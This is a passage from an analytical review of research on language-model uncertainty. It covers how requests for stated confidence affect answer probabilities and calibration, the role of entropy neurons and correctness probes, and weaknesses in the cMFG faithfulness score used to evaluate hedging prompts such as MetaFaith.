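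Asking for confidence raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732. Under the full joint prompt, the mean score exceeded accuracy in all 20 combinations, and the average ECE of 0.308 implies an accuracy of at least 42 per cent. If accuracy was close to 42 per cent, the scores were already too high before the request and became worse calibrated after it. The request changed the token score's ECE by 0.060 on average, and most of these changes were probably increases.

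Part of the rise may come from how the answers were chosen. The models always wrote the most likely token, so an answer tends to score highest after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers by asking for only a short guess. Where the two answers to a question differed, the one from the joint prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other after the joint prompt but 0.121 lower after the short-guess instruction. A fixed answer can therefore gain probability just because the text before it becomes more like its original prompt. This is less of a concern for the ranking result, since the request also changed the AUROC by −0.002 for the second set of answers.

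The request did harm ranking in one version of the test, where the reply began with "Answer:" instead of "Guess:". Adding the request there lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.709. The joint prompt tells the model to write "Guess:", so the conflict may have disrupted the model's probabilities. But the conflict lowered the AUROC by only 0.017 without the request, compared with 0.048 with it.

Users get a new answer under each prompt, so it also matters how well the token score ranks each prompt's own answers. Its AUROC was 0.775 for answers produced and scored under the short-guess instruction, and 0.757 for answers produced and scored under the joint prompt. The difference is small, and it mixes several effects because the answers, their accuracy and the output format all changed.

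The multiple-choice results are closer to those from the classification tasks. Kim and Kang compared a prompt that asked for only a letter with one that asked for a letter and a probability. In four of the five models, the ECE of the token score changed by at most 0.057. It changed much more in Qwen3.5-9B, by 0.343 on science questions and 0.148 on MMLU, and the AUROC changed by 0.173 and 0.122. However, the label "Guess:" appeared only when the prompt asked for a probability, so the request itself may not have caused these changes.

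Asking for confidence lowered answer probabilities in the base models that Zhang and colleagues tested but raised them in these instruction-tuned models. The difference could come from the type of model or from the answer format, since a single letter can't be phrased in different ways. The effect of the larger change, from the bare question to the joint prompt, also depends on the model. This change improved ranking in all the larger instruction-tuned models that Kim and Kang checked, up to 72 billion parameters, but in only 9 of 20 combinations with base models.

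A shift in the overall level of the probabilities matters to anyone who uses them to decide when to trust an answer. Kim and Kang fitted curves that converted token scores into calibrated probabilities, then applied each curve to the same answers after a different prompt. With a curve fitted for the matching prompt, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the joint prompt. Applying the joint-prompt curve to the bare question raised the score by 0.124, and applying the bare-question curve to the joint prompt raised it by 0.149. A threshold set without a request for confidence may therefore need resetting when such a request is added, even if the ranking stays the same.

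### Tone, and an instruction to report the softmax

The tone of a prompt can weaken the link between stated confidence and answer probabilities. Zhang and colleagues placed short remarks before the questions they gave to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The remarks criticised the model's last answer, praised it, or were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In a separate condition, they told the model to make its confidence rating reflect the softmax probabilities from its final layer.

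| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect the softmax | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Approving, critical and irrelevant remarks all significantly raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with answer probability. The paper attributes these changes to tone, but irrelevant remarks raised confidence slightly more than criticism did. Only the additional rise after approval is likely to come from tone, and the rest could come from putting any odd text before the questions.

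The lower correlations are not clear evidence that the models lost access to their intrinsic confidence. The correlation can fall if more ratings reach the top of the scale, because the ratings then vary less. The remarks also came before the answers, so they could have changed the answer probabilities as well as the ratings.

The instruction to reflect the softmax changed the correlation by −0.043, which was not significant. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from about −0.11 to +0.03, so the instruction can have helped these models only slightly, if at all.

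The architecture makes this unsurprising. When a model writes its rating, attention gives it access to the inputs to each layer at the answer's position, but not to the last layer's output or the softmax calculated from it. Later positions receive the chosen token as input without its probability, so the model could only estimate that probability from earlier layers.

### How a prompt could flatten the probabilities

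A prompt could change a model's answer probabilities, but not its preferred answer, by acting on entropy neurons. These units in the last feed-forward layer flatten or sharpen the next-token distribution. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they work in several models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Just before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. This step, called layer normalisation, also centres the vector, but the rescaling is what matters here. Let s be the part of the vector that affects the logits and n a part that the unembedding nearly ignores, with s and n perpendicular. Up to a constant, the logits are

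W s / √(‖s‖² + ‖n‖²),

where W is the unembedding matrix. Entropy neurons write mostly to n. They add nothing to the top of this fraction but increase the bottom, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

Suppose three options have logits of 4, 2 and 0 when n is zero, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If n grows until ‖n‖² is three times ‖s‖², the denominator doubles and the logits become 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first option is still the most likely, but the model's confidence in it is much lower.

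This mechanism can damage ranking as well as calibration. Suppose two questions have two options each, and the preferred option leads by 3 logits on the first and 2 on the second, which gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88. If entropy neurons halve the logits on the first question only, the probability of its preferred option falls to 0.82, below the second question's 0.88. Both answers stay the same, but the model is now more confident in the second. So a prompt that activated these neurons more on some questions than on others could change the AUROC without changing accuracy.

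To test the mechanism in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons to their average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated this while holding the normalisation factor fixed. Fixing the factor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

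Later work supports the role of normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its predictions by over 3 per cent but changed its prediction error by only 0.1 per cent. In versions of the model without layer normalisation, removing the same neurons had almost no effect on prediction error.

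Earlier text can control the activation of these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. The model predicted the second copy with high confidence, and the activation of several entropy neurons changed. When the researchers capped one neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Its activation also dropped when they disabled attention heads that detect repeated text. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the error when the model was right and reduced it when the model was confidently wrong.

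*INTRYGUE* (2026) extends this to question answering with a supplied passage. Removing 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

No published study seems to have measured entropy neurons with and without an uncertainty prompt. Under request 2, the base models' answer probabilities were lower, with no significant change in accuracy. More active entropy neurons would produce this result, but so would many other changes to the logits. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models instead of prompts. It finds that base and instruction-tuned versions share most of their entropy neurons, and that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between the versions. A prompt could still change how active the shared neurons are.

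Entropy neurons are also unlikely to produce the self-assessment behind a later confidence rating. They act in the last layer, and later positions don't receive that layer's output, so their activity at the answer can affect the rating only by changing which answer token is chosen. Kumaran and colleagues likewise treat them as calibrating the output, separately from the computation of a confidence state. If a joint prompt activated them, the answer probabilities could become less calibrated while stated confidence stayed the same.

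### Whether correctness stays readable in the middle layers

Even if asking for confidence left the answer probabilities unchanged, a probe might no longer be able to predict correctness from the middle layers. Miao and Ungar's reversed angles don't settle whether it could. No published study seems to have trained a correctness probe on answers given without a request for confidence and tested it on answers given with one.

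The closest experiment used statements supplied by the researchers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The model saw either a statement alone, such as "The city of Paris is in France," or a statement placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". The researchers read the activations at the final token.

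Probes trained on the plain version often did worse when the question was present. For simple statements about cities, the AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers. For statements that required counting, such as how many of several listed cities are in Germany, a large gap persisted across layers. Probes for arithmetic were more robust. A uniform shift in the activations can't explain these drops, since it would leave the AUROC unchanged.

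Information about truth was still present when the prompt included an instruction, at least for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues also trained new probes with an instruction present. A probe trained on one-step sums reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the simple factual statements, compared with 0.96 when the training and test prompts had no instruction. For two-step sums, transfer was weak without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. Asking the model to judge a statement seems to have made truth easier to read in a consistent way across these tasks, even though the old probes became less reliable.

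For the simple factual statements, the weights of probes trained with and without the question were also almost perpendicular. Together with the failed transfer, this suggests that the probes were not interchangeable. However, probes trained under differently worded instructions, such as requests for "True/False" or "Yes/No" answers, were closely aligned with each other. If the same holds for confidence requests, a probe trained under one request might work under another but fail on plain answers.

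The parallel is loose because the models judged supplied statements instead of their own answers. The two versions also ended in different tokens, one in a full stop and the other in a colon, but a control with a full stop in both gave consistent results in the layers where truth was readable.

Even wording that has nothing to do with confidence can affect how well a probe works. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that the AUROC of one type of probe for predicting the ground truth fell by 8.1 points when a minimal prompt replaced the standard one. The paper tentatively suggests that the best probes for a given model rely on features that are predictive but brittle. A similar fall after adding a confidence request would therefore be evidence of extra harm from that request only if an unrelated instruction caused a smaller fall.

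The layer also matters when testing whether a probe transfers to new prompt wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes in Gemma 2 9B to detect a label defined by a rule in the prompt, then tested them on prompt templates left out of the training data. At layer 28, the transferred probe scored 0.984, 0.016 below a newly trained one. At layers 8 and 16, even a new probe was at chance, so the transferred probe's failure there can't be attributed to the change of wording. The label was unrelated to whether the model's own answer was correct, but correctness probes can be checked against newly trained ones in the same way.

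Results from one model may not hold for others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested how well correctness probes transfer between question sets, not between prompts. In a Llama model, the transferred probes kept about four fifths of their advantage over always guessing the more common label. In a Gemma model, they did worse on average than that guess, even though probes had a larger advantage on their original questions in this model than in a Qwen model. If transfer between prompts varies as much across models, asking for confidence could leave a probe useful in one model and useless in another, even if the answer probabilities of both hardly change.

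## Do instructions to hedge or reflect make stated confidence more faithful?

A model's wording is faithful if it expresses as much confidence in an answer as the model has by some intrinsic measure, such as how consistently it gives that answer, whether or not the answer is right. For example, a model that names KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib on every run is wrong, but stating the answer without a hedge is still faithful. Instructions to hedge usually raise the standard faithfulness score, and telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty raises the score further. However, much of this improvement could come from the model sounding less sure in general, without its hedges being any better matched to the answers it is less sure of.

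### Measuring faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the score that later studies adopted. They treat a response as a list of N assertions and compute

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness(Aₙ) − confidence(Aₙ)|.

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to assertion Aₙ, judging only by the response. Confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that do not contradict the assertion. A second language model, the judge, estimates decisiveness and checks for contradictions.

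Suppose a model writes "It is probably KRAS G12C" and 12 of 20 resampled answers agree, which gives a confidence of 0.6. If the judge rates the decisiveness of this wording at 0.7, its faithfulness is 1 − |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.9. A bare "KRAS G12C" has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6.

A model that is rarely unsure could get a high average score without ever hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average over the bins. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

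That baseline is too low. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, and all levels of intrinsic confidence occur, cMFG is about

1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2.

The table applies this formula to a model that uses the same wording in every answer. Each hedge's decisiveness is the average probability people assigned to it in a survey, which Yona and colleagues also used to check their judge.

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
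|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| "Probably" | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.51 | 0.75 |

A model could therefore score 0.71 on cMFG by writing "probably" in every answer. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, but a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would score 0.67. A rise in cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 is weak evidence that hedges follow intrinsic confidence. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence across answers is a better test, because repeating the same hedge cannot raise it.

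### Asking for hedges

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on PopQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged. The researchers then told them to hedge when they were uncertain, and only then, with or without worked examples.

On PopQA, GPT-4's cMFG rose from 0.53 to 0.58 with the instruction and to 0.63 with the examples. Gemini Ultra's rose from 0.54 to 0.70 with the instruction but was 0.53 with the examples. No other model scored above 0.57 on PopQA, and the highest score on Natural Questions was 0.59.

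The instruction lowered average decisiveness only slightly. A uniform drop would have had to lower it to about 0.72 to produce Gemini Ultra's 0.70, so the model probably hedged more often on answers with low agreement. Even so, Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence in two of the best combinations of model and prompt. They also excluded questions that a model declined to answer, and the share of declined questions rose from 1 to 10 per cent with the instruction to hedge. If the model declined the questions it was least sure about, the two prompts were not tested on comparable answers.

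*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science and reading tasks. A simple request to hedge raised average cMFG in every model, by 0.01 to 0.13. By the formula, lowering the decisiveness of every answer from 1 to 0.9 would raise cMFG by 0.09, so a small drop in decisiveness across all answers could account for most of these gains. Three other wordings, including one that asked the model to convey its confidence "as a human would", worked about equally well.

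Liu and colleagues also found that average decisiveness and average intrinsic confidence were significantly correlated across datasets and prompts in only two of the 16 models. Because these correlations are between averages, even a high one would be little evidence that a model hedges on the right questions.

Adding more elaborate prompts to the simple request did not help much. Liu and colleagues tested twelve such additions on three datasets with five models, and the largest average gain in cMFG for any model was 0.08. Worked examples that included reasoning about uncertainty were among the most effective, raising cMFG by 0.02 to 0.08. Giving the model a shy personality lowered cMFG slightly in two models, raised it in one and left it unchanged in the other two.

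### Metacognitive prompts

Liu and colleagues' method, MetaFaith, draws on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A strong language model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) writes a system instruction for the model being tested, using one of three strategies. The first asks the tested model to reflect on its confidence before it answers. The second tells it that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity" and can detect its own uncertainty accurately. The third adds a list of hedges, each with a probability, to that description. The user's message still contains the simple request to hedge.

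The researchers generated 20 instructions for each strategy and used the third one from each set in their main tests, which covered 14 models. Average cMFG rose by up to 0.24 compared with the simple request, and accuracy changed little.

However, HaluEval, which asks whether a given answer contains a hallucination, had a large effect on the averages of two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average across all ten datasets rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but its HaluEval score rose from 0.00 to 0.68. Without HaluEval, its average would have risen by 0.06 instead of 0.12, and GPT-4o-Mini's by 0.09 instead of 0.13. A score of zero means that wording and confidence were as far apart as possible, for example because all 20 samples contradicted a fully decisive answer. That is implausible for a yes-or-no question, so the judge may have had trouble with such short answers.

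The table shows how much the description of metacognitive ability contributes to cMFG in an ablation on PopQA. The values are for instructions written by GPT-4o. Instructions written by Claude scored within 0.04 of them.

| Model | Simple request | List of hedges only | Reflection | Sensitivity | Sensitivity and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
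| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The list of hedges alone, without metacognitive framing, produced between 46 and 84 per cent of the full method's gain, and most of the gain in three of the four models, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the framing is crucial. The probabilities in the list also come from the survey that the researchers used to check their judge, so the list gives the model roughly the scale on which the judge will score its hedges. This could raise cMFG even if the model did not get better at estimating its own uncertainty.

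None of the scores in the table exceeds the 0.75 that a model could get by calling every answer "about even", so we can't tell from them whether the models hedged indiscriminately. Liu and colleagues evaluated the metacognitive prompts by cMFG and accuracy, not by the correlation between wording and confidence.

For each of 120 examples, three graduate students compared three responses given under a metacognitive prompt with three given under the simple request. In 83 per cent of cases, they judged that the metacognitive responses conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully, reliably and informatively. This is good evidence that the hedges were more useful to read. But with only three responses of each kind per example, the students could form only a rough impression of whether the wording matched the model's intrinsic confidence.

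### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model might use hedges consistently but differently from how people do. If it wrote "perhaps" only when nearly all its samples agreed, cMFG would be low, but a reader who knew this pattern could still learn the model's confidence from the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests for this in 13 models on 11 datasets.

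The researchers told the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contained it, and they did the same for sentences with no hedge. The table gives these averages for four hedges in Qwen3-32B. SelfAware mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

| Hedge | PopQA | HaluEval | SelfAware | SciQ |
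|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "Might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The hedges fall in a sensible order on most of these tasks, but the intrinsic confidence that goes with each hedge varies from task to task. For example, "possibly" on a science question went with higher intrinsic confidence than "probably" on PopQA. Across the 13 models, a hedge's average confidence on one part of a dataset predicted the confidence of sentences from another part with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the sentences came from a different dataset.

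When the researchers ranked the hedges by intrinsic confidence on each dataset, the median model had a rank correlation of 0.77 between datasets. The median fell to 0.39 when they left out the category for no hedge. Most models therefore separate hedged from unhedged sentences fairly consistently, but the order of the hedges themselves varies much more between datasets.

Part of the instability could arise even if a model followed the same rule on every task. Suppose its intrinsic confidence is always either 0.5 or 1, and it writes "probably" in 80 per cent of the first cases and 20 per cent of the second. On a hard task where the two are equally common, the average confidence behind "probably" is

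(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.60.

On an easy task where 90 per cent of cases have a confidence of 1, the same rule gives 0.85. The researchers found that the averages tended to be higher on datasets where models were more accurate. A change in the average is therefore not clear evidence that the model changed how it uses the word. Even so, a reader would need to know how hard the task is for the model to attach one probability to "probably".

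The researchers also tried a metacognitive system prompt on four of the models, which added a sentence about the model's high metacognitive sensitivity and self-awareness to the usual instructions. They measured how much the averages for different hedges varied within a dataset by dividing their standard deviation by their mean.

| Model | Usual hedging prompt | With metacognitive sentence |
|---|---|---|
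| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In all four models, the choice of hedge became less informative about intrinsic confidence, and the average error of predictions within a dataset rose slightly. These results are compatible with the higher cMFG scores in MetaFaith, because a prompt can bring the overall confidence a model expresses closer to its intrinsic confidence while making individual hedges less informative.

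### Cautious and confident framings

A prompt can also move numerical ratings up or down by asking for caution or confidence. SteerConf, the 2025 method that Miao and Ungar compared with their two-pass steering, asks for ratings under several such prompts and combines them. In their tests on MATH, it lowered the ECE of two models' ratings but roughly tripled it for Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE had started much lower.

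A general shift in the ratings could explain this pattern. Lowering every rating helps a model that is far too confident, but harms one whose ratings are already close to its accuracy. The changes in ratings between framings could still be informative, for instance if ratings shift more on answers the model is unsure of. Showing this would require combined ratings that rank answers better than the ratings from any single framing. SteerConf is also designed to match ratings to correctness, so a lower ECE does not show that the ratings have become more faithful to intrinsic confidence. The tests of attitude cues showed that text which changes the average rating can also weaken the correlation between ratings and answer probabilities.

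### Reasoning as a source of evidence

Written reasoning gives a model more to base its rating on. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. By default, the model was regularly overconfident when it answered and then rated its confidence, while semantic entropy remained reliable. Forcing it to write a long chain of reasoning before the answer made its ratings much more informative, even on factual questions that need no reasoning.

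Reasoning may have improved the ratings either by helping the model report a signal it already had or by adding new evidence to the text, such as a list of candidate answers, from which any reader could estimate the model's confidence. To distinguish these explanations, Podolak and Verma gave only the reasoning to a separate model, which produced very similar ratings. The rating may therefore depend mostly on the alternatives that appear in the text.

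On this account, long reasoning resembles repeated sampling. If the model considers three possible authors for a book and never settles on one, its reasoning shows much the same uncertainty as a set of conflicting samples. The confidence rating can then be faithful even if the model has no stored assessment of its answer.

However, the separate model's success doesn't rule out an internal signal, because the reasoning may contain phrases such as "I'm not sure" that could come from one. One test would be to remove these phrases but keep the candidate answers, then see whether both models' ratings stay the same. Another would be to give the original model the reasoning from a different run on the same question. If its rating followed that reasoning, the text would be the main source of the rating.

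Written reasoning is probably not the main reason for MetaFaith's gains. In the ablation, instructions to reflect before answering scored about the same as instructions that only described the model as sensitive to its own uncertainty. Asking for reflection can also make stated confidence less faithful. Fact-and-Reflection, an earlier method, has a model state relevant facts and reason about them before it gives its confidence. When Liu and colleagues tested it across four models and four datasets, cMFG was between 0.17 and 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the simple request. A model that always answered with the same decisiveness would score at least 0.5 if all levels of intrinsic confidence occurred, so the method may have changed the spread of intrinsic confidence as well as the wording.

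### Training compared with prompting

A prompt can only use whatever connection a model already has between its uncertainty and its words, while training can create a new one. Seo and colleagues found that telling models to consider their answers barely improved how well their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, but training improved it greatly.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trains the model on an explicit target, a percentage based on ten sampled answers, while under a prompt such as MetaFaith's the model has to express its confidence without being given a value for it. But training on a measured target can also fail, as the preregistered version did.

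The training target in that study also counts how many of the samples are correct, whereas Yona and colleagues' score uses how many agree. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the training target is low but agreement is perfect. A model that learned to state low confidence in such cases would be better calibrated but less faithful. Training on agreement alone would have the opposite effect, because it would teach the model to sound sure of its consistent mistakes.

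### Hedges in the samples

A request to hedge can change a model's samples as well as its wording. Suppose that 18 of 20 samples agree with an answer under a plain prompt. A bare statement of the answer then has a faithfulness of 0.9. Under a hedging prompt, the model words its answer with a decisiveness of 0.6, and only 12 of 20 samples agree with it. Faithfulness rises to 1 because the two numbers match. But the hedged answer scores only 0.7 when measured against the plain-prompt samples, so the hedging prompt would have made the model less faithful to the confidence it had under the plain prompt.

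An example in *MetaFaith* shows that this problem occurs in practice. Asked for the author of *The New Troy*, GPT-4o-Mini answered that the author was uncertain and that the title could refer to several works. Most of the 20 samples also said that the author was uncertain or unknown, so the judge found them consistent with the answer and gave it an intrinsic confidence of 1. Because the answer sounded unsure, it counted as unfaithful. Agreement among the samples was supposed to measure how firmly the model held to a particular author, but here it measured how consistently the model expressed doubt.

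The studies differ in how clearly they identify the prompt behind the samples.

| Study | Prompt used for the samples that measure intrinsic confidence |
|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Not specified in the main text, though an illustration includes hedged samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Apparently the hedging prompt, since the published samples contain hedges |
| *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* | Not stated separately, but all the answers came from hedging prompts |

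The test of the metacognitive sentence has the same problem. The averages for different hedges could have moved closer together because the model's hedges matched its confidence less closely, or because the new prompt made the level of agreement among its samples more similar across questions.

Scoring each answer separately against samples from the plain prompt and samples from the hedging prompt would separate these effects. If hedged answers still scored higher against the plain samples, the wording would have moved closer to the model's ordinary confidence. A cleaner test would ask for hedges only after the model had finished its answer, so that the request could not affect the answer. Liu and colleagues tried a similar two-stage prompt, in which the model reviewed and reworded its response. Compared with the simple request, it raised cMFG in two models, lowered it in two and made no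 difference in one. However, the first message already asked for hedges, so the request could have affected the original answer.

The choice of intrinsic measure can matter as much as the choice of prompt. On PopQA, Liu and colleagues found that the simple request raised cMFG in two of four models when they measured confidence by agreement between samples, but lowered it in all four when they used the probability of the whole response. Hedges make a response longer, which lowers its total probability, so this result does not show that hedging harmed faithfulness. The paper also defines this confidence score as one minus the probability, so it isn't clear that higher values mean more confidence.

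### Matching behaviour without shared features

Even a strong correlation between how confidently a model words its answers and how often its samples agree would not show that the two depend on the same features. PopQA contains many questions about obscure people and works. A model could learn to hedge whenever a name is rare, without assessing its answer. Its samples would also disagree more often on these questions, because its training data contains less about them. The hedges would then look faithful even though they depended only on the rarity of the name.

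Comparing questions about equally obscure subjects would remove this explanation, but other shared causes, such as question length or type, could remain. Establishing a common internal source would therefore still require the interventions used in the studies of ratings and abstention. Hedges can also follow an intrinsic measure because something outside the model links the two, as in Ji and colleagues' steering experiment.
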